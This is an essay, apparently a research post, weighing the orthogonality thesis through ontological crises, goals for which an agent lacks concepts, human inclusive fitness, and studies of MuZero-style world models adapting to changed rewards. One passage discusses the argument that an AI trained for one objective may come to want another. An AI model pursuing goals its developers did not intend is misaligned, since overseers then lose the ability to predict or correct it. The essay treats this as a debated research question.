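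Arbital's other example matters more. People have always valued persons, and have mostly met either complete human minds or things with nothing like one. Once they learn that minds have parts, they have to decide how much they care about a chimpanzee, which has many of those parts but a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. People could agree on every fact about its brain and still disagree about how much it matters. Any translation of "person" into brain regions and abilities therefore implies how much a chimpanzee matters, even if nobody intended it to.

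The agent could ask its programmers about such cases, and their answers would provide information that physics can't. But "programmer" is also a term from the old ontology. An agent that believed programmers consisted of fundamental atoms would have to translate the term before it could identify its programmers and ask them.

### A corridor with one square too many

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a formula for translating a utility function from one finite model to another, though only for very small worlds. Each model specifies the possible states of the world, the probability that each action moves the world from one state to another, and the observations each state produces. The agent has a utility function $U$ over the states of its old model but now believes a new one.

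The method looks for a map $\phi$ that assigns to each new state $s$ a probability for each old state $o$. The new utility function is then an average of the old scores:

$$U'(s) = \sum_o \phi(o \mid s)\, U(o).$$

To find a good map, de Blanc pairs it with a second map from the old model to the new one and checks whether each model can stand in for the other. The agent can predict the result of an action directly in the new model, or it can translate the present state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. The two predictions should agree, and so should the two made the same way starting from the old model. The models should also agree about what the agent will observe. A computer adjusts both maps to minimize the total disagreement.

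The example is an agent in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program began with random mappings between the old and new squares and repeatedly improved them by small changes. In the best of ten runs, it matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle square about evenly between the old second and third squares. The right end therefore scores 1 and every other square 0, as most people would expect.

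The same map translates other goals less cleanly. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the new fourth square would score 1 and the new third square about 0.5. A person might well match the old third square to the new third square instead. Nothing about the corridor makes either reading correct, and the agent gets the first because of how the program measures disagreement.

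De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. It covers only finite models, and the sensors and actions must stay the same. Even in the corridor, where the map has 20 entries, the program often got stuck at solutions that no small change could improve. A model with 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states, so a map between two such models has about $10^{18}$ entries. A map between a model of atoms and a model of quantum fields would be far larger.

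Colthurst (2013) raises two objections with opposite implications for orthogonality. The first is that the agent seldom needs to search for a map from its old concepts to its new ones, because the evidence for a new theory usually supplies it. Special relativity, for example, set a limit on velocities and also explained how to combine them. This objection helps the defenders of orthogonality. A theory of the nucleus that didn't explain what chemists had been calling carbon would be a poor theory, so an agent that learns nuclear physics properly gets most of the translation without a separate search.

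The other objection is that a correct map can still produce the wrong goal. Suppose an agent wants to get as far as possible along a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and then learns that there are a hundred. If each new position takes the score of the old one it lies in, positions 40 to 49 all score 4. An agent at 42 gains nothing by moving to 43, although it surely wanted to go further. Colthurst would smooth the scores using "meta-preferences", which are preferences about what a utility function should be like. They might favour smooth functions or simple ones.

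A commenter replied that de Blanc's map uses probabilities and so needn't produce a staircase. The corridor example supports this, since an agent that scored the four squares 1, 2, 3 and 4 would score the five squares about 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4. But Colthurst gives another example that no map can handle, in which a robot that is risk-averse about one resource discovers a second. Its old goal doesn't determine how cautious to be with the new resource, so its designers have to decide or leave it to chance.

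### Does a new ontology bring a new goal?

Jessica Taylor uses ontology shifts to argue against strong orthogonality. More intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic ontologies, and goals are most naturally stated in terms of an ontology, so Taylor concludes that intelligence and goals are correlated. Taylor finds the known methods for translating goals between ontologies unsatisfying, including de Blanc's, and suspects that any method will have to distort the new ontology to fit the old goal. On this view, paperclips are a natural goal for agents of roughly human intelligence and become a stranger one as an agent's understanding grows. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* adopts the argument and objects to the idea that an agent's ontology changes while its final target "remains untouched by the update".

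How much an agent knows certainly correlates with how it words its goals, since only an agent that knows about protons can have a goal that mentions them. But a change of wording needn't change what the agent does. An engineer who learns that temperature is the average energy of moving molecules has a new definition of "keep the room at 20 degrees" but leaves the thermostat at the same setting. Taylor's conclusion needs the further premise that translating a goal distorts it or takes too many resources, which defenders of the orthogonality thesis dispute. In their view, the agent keeps its goal by reinterpreting it as faithfully as it can in the new vocabulary.

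Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* defends this with an imaginary species that values warmth for its own sake. Its scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The species could despair that the universe contains no real warmth, or conclude that warmth is valuable and consists of this motion. The entry recommends the second response as the default, and most people would agree. But it also concedes that both responses are stable, because an agent that has settled on either one has no wish to switch. Consistency alone doesn't favor one over the other, so a designer who wants the second outcome has to build the agent to reach it.

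People mostly keep their goals when their ontology changes. Physics students learn that solid objects consist of quantum fields and that, on some interpretations, the world has no single history. Few ontology shifts could be bigger, yet as a commenter on lumpenspace's essay observed, the students don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex. In Taylor's argument, intelligence affects goals through changes in ontology, and the students have gone through one. A physics course doesn't make them vastly more intelligent, but if only a large gain in intelligence would change what they want, something other than the ontology shift must be the cause.

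Another commenter offered people who stop believing in God as a counterexample, since they often do change their goals. *Rescuing the utility function* discusses someone who thinks that goodness is whatever God wants and then loses that belief. This person could despair, find the nearest thing to a God and obey that, or go back to the moral feelings that came before the theory and work out what they imply in a world without God. It favors the last option, but again admits that all three are consistent.

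Quantum mechanics explains what paintings and people consist of, so everything a student cared about has a counterpart in the new ontology. When a person loses faith, however, nothing in their new ontology corresponds to God's wishes, and no new data could measure them. A goal about diamonds resembles the first case because nuclear physics explains carbon, while a goal about fundamental carbon resembles the second because our universe has none. So Taylor's argument is strong for goals about things that are missing from a better theory, but much weaker for goals about ordinary objects that the theory explains, which seem to me to include paperclips.

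Gillis argues in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* that people survive these crises because they have no single fixed goal. A person reacts to a new idea differently in the morning, when hungry or after an argument, and these reactions gradually merge, changing the person's values. If this is the only way to survive such a crisis, any machine capable of original science must let its values drift, so it couldn't stay committed to paperclips. But Gillis doesn't show that it is the only way. The corridor agent kept its one fixed goal, though its crisis was tiny. The physics students are also evidence against him, because they absorb the new theory with little sign of change in what they enjoy.

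### Weighing diamonds instead of counting atoms

The students probably get through the course so easily because their tastes were never about fundamental physics. A realistic diamond maximizer's goal might not be about fundamental physics either. According to Arbital, such an agent would probably model the world at several levels, thinking about wings when designing an aeroplane, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when building a reactor. "Diamond" could then be a coarse category, defined partly by how diamonds look and behave, that would stay the same when the agent revised the levels beneath it. Nobody has a mathematical theory of reasoning with such multi-level models, even for agents with unlimited computing power, so this is only a suggestion about where the solution lies.

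A coarse category also greatly reduces the work an agent must do for each stone. A one-carat diamond weighs a fifth of a gram and contains about $10^{22}$ carbon atoms. Checking the bonds of every atom would take an enormous amount of work, whereas weighing the stone would give nearly the same answer with one multiplication. Weight alone can't distinguish diamond from graphite, which is also pure carbon but has only three neighbours for each atom. Graphite is much less dense, so measuring the volume as well separates the two. The agent can weigh stones equally well before and after it discovers the nucleus.

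Lumpenspace's claim that a maximizer must keep translating between physics and its everyday concept is therefore partly right. The agent can use a coarse test for most evaluations, but it needs the detailed definition when it considers something unusual, such as a new material that might pass the density test without being diamond. An agent that searches hard for the easiest way to raise its score will come across such things often, so it will still have to do some translating. How much depends on how often the coarse test and the detailed definition disagree about the plans it considers, which we can't determine from the thought experiment.

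Translation itself is a one-off cost, but the agent incurs it again at each ontology shift. If the shifts cost $F_1, \dots, F_m$, the share of the agent's lifetime computation that goes on its awkward goal becomes

$$\frac{F_1 + \dots + F_m + nc}{B},$$

with $n$ evaluations at an extra cost of $c$ each and a lifetime budget of $B$, as before. Arbital predicts that the shifts will start long before the agent reaches new physics, because it will keep finding more efficient ways to represent what it already knows. This makes $m$ larger than the history of physics would suggest. On the other hand, an agent adopts a more efficient representation to save computation, and it can include the price of translating its goal when it decides whether to switch. Discoveries in physics leave it less choice, but they are rarer, and they usually come with most of the map.

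Programmers might also be able to write the translator only once. Arbital proposes restricting the agent's hypotheses to a language in which people can find the categories, and then writing a program that searches any model for something with diamond's structure, in which each unit bonds to four similar units arranged in a tetrahedron. The agent would rerun the search each time its model shifted. Commenters on the entry argue that the whole problem arises from writing the goal by hand. One argues that whatever process first taught the agent what a programmer is can teach it again under a new theory. That seems right for concepts an agent learns from data, as trained networks do. The same commenter accepts that getting an agent to care about things in the outside world remains a real problem.

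More computation doesn't help with carbon-14 or the chimpanzee. It may make matters worse, since a more capable agent can build many things that its old categories were never used to classify. Each yes-or-no case needs one bit of information from outside physics, and if nobody supplies it, the answer will depend on an accident of the translation method, as with the third square in the corridor. These choices don't threaten strong orthogonality, because a bit takes no effort to store and an agent that includes carbon-14 is no less capable than one that leaves it out. But the designers should worry, because they wanted one particular goal and may get a slightly different one after the first shift and a more different one after the tenth.

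## Worms, humans and goals they have no concept for

In the hard cases of carbon-14 and the chimpanzee, the agents already had a rough version of the concept their goal needed. Other agents lack the concept entirely. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and avoids very warm and very cold places, but it can't want a nice job, because nothing in its nervous system represents jobs. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, the 2026 essay behind the opening premise of the critics' case, uses the worm to argue that an agent's world model limits what it can want, and adds that greater intelligence doesn't remove the limit.

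### Revealed and internal goals

A revealed goal, in the essay's terms, is one that an observer ascribes to something. For example, an observer could describe both growing ice crystals and people who have children as trying to spread their own form. An internal goal is one that the agent itself represents, as when a person pictures a better job and knows what would count as getting it. An observer can describe a revealed goal in terms the agent lacks, so a worm with no idea of a gene can have spreading its genes as a revealed goal, but not as an internal one.

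The essay's definition of revealed goals casts doubt on its conclusion that the orthogonality thesis is much easier to defend for them. Under that definition, a thing's revealed goal is whatever propagation led to the thing being there to observe, so everything that lasts has some version of the same goal. Like everything else, a paperclip maximizer would have the revealed goal of keeping itself going, and its interest in paperclips would be an internal goal. The dispute about orthogonality is therefore mostly about internal goals.

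*An informal definition of goals for embedded agents* proposes that an agent's goals are the events in its model of itself that are likely, but only if the agent acts to make them happen. It isn't clear that a worm has any goals in this sense. According to the Salk Institute's *Tiny worms make complex decisions, too* (2022), worms can take several factors into account when choosing between two actions. But an animal can do that without a model of itself, so a worm leaving a hot patch may have no internal goal even about heat.

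The worm is weak evidence against the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis is about highly intelligent agents and Bostrom already made an exception for very simple ones. Humans, with about 86 billion neurons, can easily want a job. If anything, the comparison suggests that the limit weakens as agents become more capable. The essay needs a separate argument to show that the limit never disappears.

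### Concepts too large for any agent

According to that argument, an agent is smaller than the world it is part of, so its model has to compress the world, and some concepts will be too large to fit in the model.

The cleanest demonstrations of orthogonality do not face this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses "dualistic" for agents like AIXI, which stand outside their environment, interact with it only through fixed channels and have to be larger than it is. Arbital notes that explicit formulas exist for agents that are larger than their environments and optimize any chosen goal. It adds that nobody knows of a reason why practical versions of these agents could exist for worthwhile happiness but not for paperclips. That is fair for those two goals, but it doesn't follow that every goal has a practical agent that could optimize it.

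A counting argument shows that some goals cannot fit in an agent's limited memory. A row of ten switches has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible settings. A yes-or-no goal labels each setting good or bad, so there are $2^{1{,}024}$ such goals. An agent with 500 bits in which to store its goal can distinguish at most $2^{500}$ of them, a tiny fraction. With 300 switches there are about $10^{90}$ settings, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no agent, however intelligent, could store a complete list of good and bad settings at one atom per entry.

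So the essay is right that some concepts are too large for any agent inside the world, but almost all of these goals are lists without a pattern. "At least half the switches are on" is also a goal about 300 switches, and it takes one line to write. An agent can check it by walking along the row and keeping a count, which needs nine bits, and can forget each switch after passing it. An agent much smaller than its world can therefore have goals about a large part of that world if the goals have some regularity it can use.

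The need to compress also doesn't determine which concepts an agent leaves out. Someone with shelf space for 200 books can't fit a whole library but can fit almost any book in it. Similarly, an agent that has to leave out most concepts can still make room for nearly any single concept of ordinary size, or its designer can do so in advance.

Defenders can dismiss the patternless goals with Arbital's payment test. If aliens offered people a fortune to put 300 switches into any setting on some enormous random list, people would be as stuck as an agent that valued those settings for their own sake. Arbital treats the goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd the same way. Strong orthogonality and Armstrong's restriction to feasible complexity both exclude such goals.

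That exemption doesn't cover finding a job, since people do it without any help from aliens, so the difficulty comes from the worm. Neither the random list nor the worm threatens strong orthogonality, because the list is intractable for everyone and the worm isn't highly intelligent. An intelligent agent that lacks a concept of ordinary size would be a more serious test.

### Whatever is written in the envelope

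Such an agent can have a goal before it has the concept. Suppose its goal is to carry out whatever instruction is in a sealed envelope. If the instruction is to lower the level of radon in a house, its goal already depends on radon, even if it has never heard of the gas. People often hold goals by description like this, as when a patient wants to be rid of whatever is causing a pain, or an executor intends to carry out a will that is still sealed.

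The agent can start planning before it opens the envelope. Suppose it gives probability $p_i$ to the possibility that the envelope contains goal $U_i$, and has put the different goals on a common scale. It can then rank each action $a$ by

$$\sum_i p_i\, E[U_i \mid a].$$

Opening the envelope ranks high because the agent can do much better once it knows which goal it has. But the sum can include only goals the agent can already evaluate. For an instruction it wouldn't understand, the agent can only set aside some probability for "something I will have to learn about" and assume that knowledge and resources will be useful.

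This is a good reply to the claim that an agent cannot want anything it has no concept for. The agent needs only enough concepts to identify the envelope and understand that the writing in it is an instruction. A worm lacks even those, but any agent that could do science would have them.

The description doesn't supply the missing knowledge, though, so after reading the instruction, the agent has to learn what radon is and collect the same data as an agent that had the goal from the start. Holding the goal by description postpones this work, most of which still has to be done only once.

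If the agent never learns the concept, it has to rely on something outside itself to tell it when it has succeeded, and the extra effort can recur indefinitely. Suppose a hidden mechanism turns on a lamp when ten switches are in exactly one of their 1,024 settings, and an agent wants the lamp to come on through that mechanism, not because somebody has rewired it. The agent can recognise success at a glance, but it can't plan for it. Trying the settings one after another takes about 512 attempts on average. An agent that knows the rule, such as that every second switch must be on, needs at most ten moves. With 300 switches it would need at most 300, while the agent without the rule would never finish. Representing the goal's content lets an agent work towards the goal instead of guessing, and this advantage grows with the size of the problem.

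### Inclusive genetic fitness

Human history includes a goal that went from impossible to represent to easy to represent. The biologist William Hamilton introduced inclusive fitness in two papers in 1964. Roughly, a person's inclusive genetic fitness is

$$n + \sum_i r_i b_i.$$

Here $n$ is the number of children the person has, not counting any they have because of other people's help, $b_i$ is the number of extra children that relative $i$ has because of the person's help, and $r_i$ is how closely the two are related. For a full sister $r$ is one half, and for a first cousin it is one eighth. Someone who has one fewer child so that a full sister can have three more loses 1 and gains 1.5, so genes that dispose people to make this sacrifice can spread.

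Writers on AI often say that evolution optimized humans for inclusive fitness, but biologists are more careful. Paternotte (2020) points out in *Social evolution and the individual as maximising* that many people think natural selection makes individuals act as if they maximized their inclusive fitness, but nobody has formally justified this in general. The comparison with goals needs only the weaker claim that genes spread or disappeared largely through their effects on reproduction, including the reproduction of relatives.

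*Thou Art Godshatter* observes that no human had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. In the terms used so far, fitness was an absent variable. Our ancestors could recognise their relatives but had no access to genes. Even a rough concept of fitness would have been nearly useless for everyday choices. People can taste whether a fruit is sweet in a second, but finding out whether eating it leads to more grandchildren takes decades, and even then one fruit makes no visible difference.

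Humans evolved desires for things they could detect that tended to go with reproduction, such as food, sex and status. A comment under *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* credits the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby with making this the standard view in evolutionary psychology in the late 1980s. Biologists had often modelled animals as fitness maximizers, which was useful for predicting how they forage or choose mates, but few thought it described how animals decide. Cosmides and Tooby replaced this model with one of many separate adaptations, each suited to one part of life.

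This history partly supports *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, which conjectures that selection shapes an agent's world model so that it can represent goals that serve the revealed one. People are good at noticing food, partners and rank. But human world models now also include quarks, prime numbers and inclusive fitness itself, none of which helped our ancestors survive or reproduce. Selection produced a general ability to learn, and people have used it to form concepts that selection never favoured. So even if an agent's concepts are tied to its goals at the start, that doesn't stop it from acquiring others later.

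### Knowing about fitness without wanting it

Since 1964, the concept of inclusive fitness has become easy enough for a student to learn in an afternoon. If people had failed to value inclusive fitness only because it was hard to represent, we would expect many biology students to start valuing it after learning about it.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that people don't maximize their genetic fitness and regularly give it up for other things. In one of his thought experiments, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that does the same evolutionary job more efficiently. To rule out side effects, they would also adjust you so that you stay just as attractive to potential partners. Soares would refuse, and expects the reader to refuse too. He also asks whether parents would think almost everything of value had been lost if their children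 moved to silicon and no longer had genomes.

Answers to such questions are not very good evidence. One commenter objected that even a fitness maximizer would say no, because saying yes would hurt their reputation and therefore their fitness. People's behavior is more convincing. They use contraception when they could easily support another child, and few men ever apply to sperm banks, even though sperm banks pay men to increase their genetic fitness.

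A few people may be exceptions. *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers* replies to Soares that some humans do optimize for inclusive fitness, although its author admits being confused about what a maximizer is and has since marked the post as deprecated. On a loose definition, someone who pursues fitness through rough proxies and makes mistakes could count. Another commenter suggested that if humans colonise the galaxy, they will have increased their genetic fitness far more than any other animal, thanks to their intelligence. That would be evidence about a revealed goal, but the colonists might have gone because they liked exploring.

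A few people who really tried to maximize their inclusive fitness would help the defenders of orthogonality, by showing that a human brain can hold this goal once it has the concept. Before anyone had the concept, nobody could have inclusive fitness as an internal goal, so the difficulty of representing it did set a limit. Learning the concept removed that limit, but the goal is still rare.

One reason is that people judge a possible new goal by the goals they already have. Arbital's example is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he expects that taking it would lead to murders, which he doesn't want. Someone who loves their children and enjoys art will likewise see little reason to start caring about gene frequencies instead, however well they understand evolutionary theory.

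Evolution couldn't easily have given humans the goal in advance, either. Genes can help build a detector for sweetness, which works much the same way in everyone, but they can't so easily attach a desire to a concept that a brain will learn decades later from a book and store in connections that differ from person to person. The AI researcher Alex Turner has made this argument about human values more generally. Selection has also had very little time to respond, since only about two generations have grown up since Hamilton's papers.

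Writers who apply this history to AI usually argue for a stronger conclusion, that an AI trained for one thing will end up wanting another. Soares treats the claim that humans aren't fitness maximizers as separate and much less controversial. Critics of the analogy object that evolution took thousands of years to produce noticeable changes in mammals, whereas developers can correct an AI far more often and have other means of control that evolution lacked. Some also think this is the wrong comparison, and that researchers should ask how a genome fairly reliably gets a person to care about their family.

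These objections are good reasons not to use the human record to estimate how often AI training will go wrong. One clear case is still enough to show that having a concept is different from wanting what it describes. But the objections suggest that the order of events matters. Human desires took shape long before anyone could think about inclusive fitness. An AI that has learned biology from textbooks has the concept before its developers begin rewarding it, so training could in principle attach a goal to that concept directly.

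## MuZero: a world model learned for one objective

In reinforcement learning, engineers train a program by giving it a numerical reward for what it does. The program can learn its concepts and its objective at the same time, in which case the objective affects which concepts it learns. The clearest example is MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, which learns a world model only to score well at one game.

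### How MuZero plans

AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for board games, looked ahead using rules that its programmers supplied. MuZero has to learn a substitute for those rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the three functions that make up its model.

The representation function $h$ turns what the program has seen so far, such as the recent screens of a video game, into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and a new hidden state. The prediction function $f$ takes a hidden state and returns a policy (a probability for each possible move) and a value (the total reward to expect from there on). In symbols,

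$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

To choose a move, MuZero applies $h$ once and then $g$ and $f$ repeatedly to explore a tree of possible futures. It concentrates on moves that $f$ rates as likely or that have led to high values so far. Each search runs 800 simulations in Go, chess or shogi, and 50 in an Atari game.

To train, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game, applies $h$ to the first position, and then applies $g$ five times using the moves that were played. At each step, the predicted reward should match the real reward, the policy should match the moves that the search preferred, and the value should match the final result or, in Atari, the rewards that followed plus a later value estimate. Training adjusts all three functions together to reduce the errors in these predictions. Training never compares a hidden state with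 the next screen, so the hidden state need not contain enough information to redraw the screen or correspond to the real state of the game.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a record for the average score across 57 Atari games. Earlier programs that learned to predict whole screens had done much worse at Atari. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that those programs used most of their capacity on details that didn't matter for play.

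### A corridor with a lamp

The theory behind this kind of model comes from Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Let $\pi$ be a policy and $v$ any function that gives each state a number. A planner repeatedly computes

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = E\left[\,r + \gamma\, v(s')\,\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward for the action that $\pi$ picks in state $s$, $s'$ is the state that follows, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions, if this calculation gives the same answer in both for every policy and function in the set. They can disagree about everything else.

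For example, suppose a corridor has three squares, an exit at the right-hand end, and a lamp that is on or off. An agent can step left, step right or flip the lamp. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The best value is 1 from the third square, 0.9 from the second and 0.81 from the first, whether or not the lamp is on. A model that merges "second square, lamp on" with "second square, lamp off" therefore predicts every reward, value and best move correctly. In this model, flipping the lamp uses up a turn and changes nothing else.

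If the goal changes so that the agent is rewarded only when it leaves with the lamp on, the best value from the second square is still 0.9 if the lamp is on, but 0.81 if it is off, because the agent has to spend a turn turning it on. The merged model is in the same state in both cases, so any value computed from that state is wrong in at least one of them. The lamp is an absent variable in this model, even though the agent's camera shows it clearly on every turn.

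Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) prove a general version in *Proper Value Equivalence*. If the values of all the policies under consideration depend on only one part of the state, a model can give the other part any behaviour and still get all those values right. They also show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training pushes it towards a model of this kind.

The theorem establishes what a model can leave out, but a trained network may still keep some of it. Training puts no strong pressure on MuZero to remove the lamp from its hidden state, so traces of it could survive by accident. Someone could check by training a small network to read the lamp from the hidden state. If that network failed, the designers could still retrain $h$ on saved recordings, because the old screens show the lamp. They would need new experience only if the agent had hardly ever flipped the lamp, because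 the recordings would then contain too few examples of what flipping does.

A model can differ less from the true one if it has to be right about more things. The corridor has eight states, counting the two exits, and three actions. By a formula in the 2020 paper, a model that gives the right answers for three suitably different policies and eight independent functions must be the true one. An agent trained on many goals can therefore leave out much less than an agent trained on one.

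### Testing the model on unfamiliar play

A new goal usually calls for new behaviour, so a model is reusable only if it is accurate about actions that the old goal gave the agent no reason to take. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how accurate MuZero's model is in such cases. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a small spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the reward the real game gave with the reward the model predicted:

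$$\left|\;\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\;\right|.$$

When the agents followed their own policies, this error was close to zero over a step or two but grew steadily with sequence length. The researchers then tried every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three games, the error was larger for less likely sequences. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training also made large errors about the better policies the same agents learned later.

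These errors limit planning. In another experiment, He and colleagues removed the learned policy from the search, so that the search no longer favoured familiar moves. They also replaced the learned value estimates with random play inside the model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, the search then failed completely. In Cart Pole it partly worked, but much less well than the same search with a perfect model. MuZero normally does better partly because its policy keeps the search close to moves that the model predicts well.

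He and colleagues varied the policy but kept the reward in each game the same, so their results don't measure how hard a new goal would be to adopt. They do suggest that a goal can be difficult to adopt even if it needs no new concept. For example, someone might want a trained Lunar Lander agent to get the lowest score it can. The model already predicts the score, so specifying the new goal takes only a minus sign. But an agent trained to fly well seldom makes the moves that lead to a very low score, so the model is probably least accurate about those moves. The agent would also have to relearn its value estimates, because the old ones are based on it continuing to fly well.

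### Changing a 4 to a 1

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, did change the reward. Their test, an improved version of one from 2020, uses a world with two destinations. The first gives a reward of 4 and the second gives 2, so the agent learns to head for the first from almost everywhere. The first destination is inside a zone that the agent can enter but not leave.

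The experimenters then cut the reward at the first destination to 1 and start the agent inside the zone every time. The agent sees the new reward there but gets no further experience of the rest of the world. An agent that plans with its model should be able to work out that it should now go to the second destination from anywhere outside the zone.

Wan and colleagues tried this with PlaNet and DreamerV2, two programs that learn to predict images, on a simulated two-jointed arm. Both learned the first task but failed to adapt to the second. When the researchers kept old recordings, the programs continued to train on examples in which the first destination gave a reward of 4, and overestimated its reward. When the researchers cleared the recordings, DreamerV2 learned the new reward correctly, but its predictions for the rest of the world became badly wrong. This is catastrophic forgetting,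 the tendency of a neural network to lose old knowledge when it trains only on new examples.

MuZero had already failed the 2020 version of the test. Wan and colleagues attribute this partly to MuZero updating its value estimates only for positions it has visited, so what it learns about one destination doesn't change its estimates for the rest of the map.

The agents had already learned to predict both destinations and both rewards, so the new task contained no unfamiliar concept, and the change would take only a few bits to describe. PlaNet and DreamerV2 also learn from images, so their training, more than MuZero's, encouraged keeping details that don't affect the score. The difficulty was in updating everything the agents had already learned from the old reward.

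That difficulty depends heavily on design. Wan and colleagues compared three simple programs that store a separate entry for every state. All three learned the first task about equally fast, but only one adapted to the second. The only difference between that program and one of the others was that it updated the values of randomly chosen states instead of the current one. A modified version of linear Dyna, an older method, also adapted in a task with a car on a hill, because it described states in a way that meant learning about one place changed little elsewhere. The same method with a neural network did not adapt.

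Nobody told these agents that the task had changed, either. Designers who wanted to change a goal could edit the reward directly instead of waiting for the agent to discover the new one. The programs also date from 2019 and 2020, so their results shouldn't be taken as a limit on what current systems can do.

### Reusing a world model in 2026

By 2026, reuse had become a standard argument for building world models. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), an agent can take on a new task by redefining its reward, without relearning how the world works. The evidence covers a narrower case. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes that experiments on such methods usually have the agent learn without any reward in a separate phase, then introduce a reward while the world's dynamics stay fixed. These experiments don't test an agent that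 has to keep revising what it knows as both its objectives and the world change.

Whether a general model is worth learning also depends on how many tasks there are. *World Action Planner* (2026) compares robot learners that plan with a world model to those that imitate demonstrations. Planning works better when there are many tasks relative to the size of each one, as with a robot arm that has one workspace and an open-ended list of jobs. Imitation works better when there are few tasks and many possible states.

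The planner's advantage also rests on the assumption that it can score any task while planning. In the robot system, a separate network trained on images and language is used to check whether the final frame shows the job done. The world model predicts what will happen, but it doesn't have to contain the concept of a tidy table, because the other network has already learned it. Combining the two lets the robot pursue a new goal with little extra work, although the second network had to be trained first.

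*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on what an agent retains. The researchers studied whether a world model can be recovered from agents that learn only values. This may not be possible with one goal. In a maze where the only reward is for reaching the exit, an agent's values show how far each square is from the exit, so two squares at the same distance have the same value. Adding goals helps, just as distances from several towns pin down a place on a map. For each action, the researchers look for the next state whose rewards and values are consistent with what the agent expects from that action under every goal.

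The researchers trained agents to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to any of four positions, and extracted a model from the agents' values. The model was very accurate, although the values were only roughly right. The researchers then used it to plan for goals the agents had never had, including a position twice as far out as any in training and a particular speed of rotation at each joint. The resulting policies were close to optimal without further training in the real environment. Although the agents had been rewarded only for position, their values contained enough information to pursue a goal about speed.

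This is strong evidence against Millidge's claim that information irrelevant to the reward cannot be recovered, if "irrelevant" covers everything that is not part of the reward. But speed is relevant in a way the lamp is not, because an arm's speed affects where its tip will be a moment later, and an agent that values positions has to take that into account. The lamp affects nothing that the corridor agent values. Letcher and colleagues hypothesise that agents with a few narrow goals tend to learn accurate models of all the variables those goals depend on, which include speed but not the lamp.

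One of their theorems seems to go further. In a finite world without chance, a single goal is enough to recover the whole model for almost every possible reward function. "Almost every" is meant in a technical sense here. If each state's reward were drawn separately at random, no two states would be exactly alike, so none could be merged. But the goals people write down are usually exceptions to the theorem. A reward for reaching an exit, for example, is exactly the same whether the lamp is on or off.

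Larger networks had more accurate models, and planning with those models worked better for new goals. Across agents of different sizes, those that performed better on their own goals also had more accurate models (a rank correlation of 0.98). Switching goals therefore seems to get easier as agents become more capable, when the new goal depends on the same variables as the old one. However, the agents received the joint angles and speeds directly, which made the task easier than having to discover them from images.

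The learning method also matters. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained two nearly identical networks to solve the same maze, one with a method that learns values and the other with a method that mainly learns which action to take. Both succeeded, but the value-learning network came to represent positions similarly when they played equivalent roles in the maze, while the other did so when they called for the same move. In selected Atari games, representations that reflected the structure of the environment transferred better to new tasks. Two agents with the same goal and equal skill can therefore differ in how easily they take up a new goal.

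### Swapping goals or building another agent

Millidge's case against agents that can switch goals is based on the computation they need as well as the extra information they have to carry. An agent that plans from scratch before each action can take a new goal immediately, but needs a lot of computation at every step. A network that goes straight from a situation to an action needs much less when it runs, because engineers have already put the planning effort into training it for one goal. Millidge concludes that designers have to trade flexibility against efficiency, and that fully flexible agents are neither the default nor the ideal.

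Millidge gives no measurements, but Grimm and colleagues do in their 2020 paper. They trained small models either to predict the next state or to be value equivalent, then used each model to learn a policy. The value-equivalent models led to better policies in every comparison they report, and the advantage was greatest when the models had the least capacity. So specializing does save resources, as Millidge says, but the saving seems to matter less for an agent with capacity to spare. The tasks were too small to support conclusions about the space of all possible goals.

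The orthogonality thesis is about design, so none of this bears on it. As one commenter on Millidge's essay put it, a paperclip maximizer and an agent with a different goal need not share any code, let alone be identical except for a small block of data labeled "goals". The thesis can still be true even if a designer has to build the second agent from scratch.

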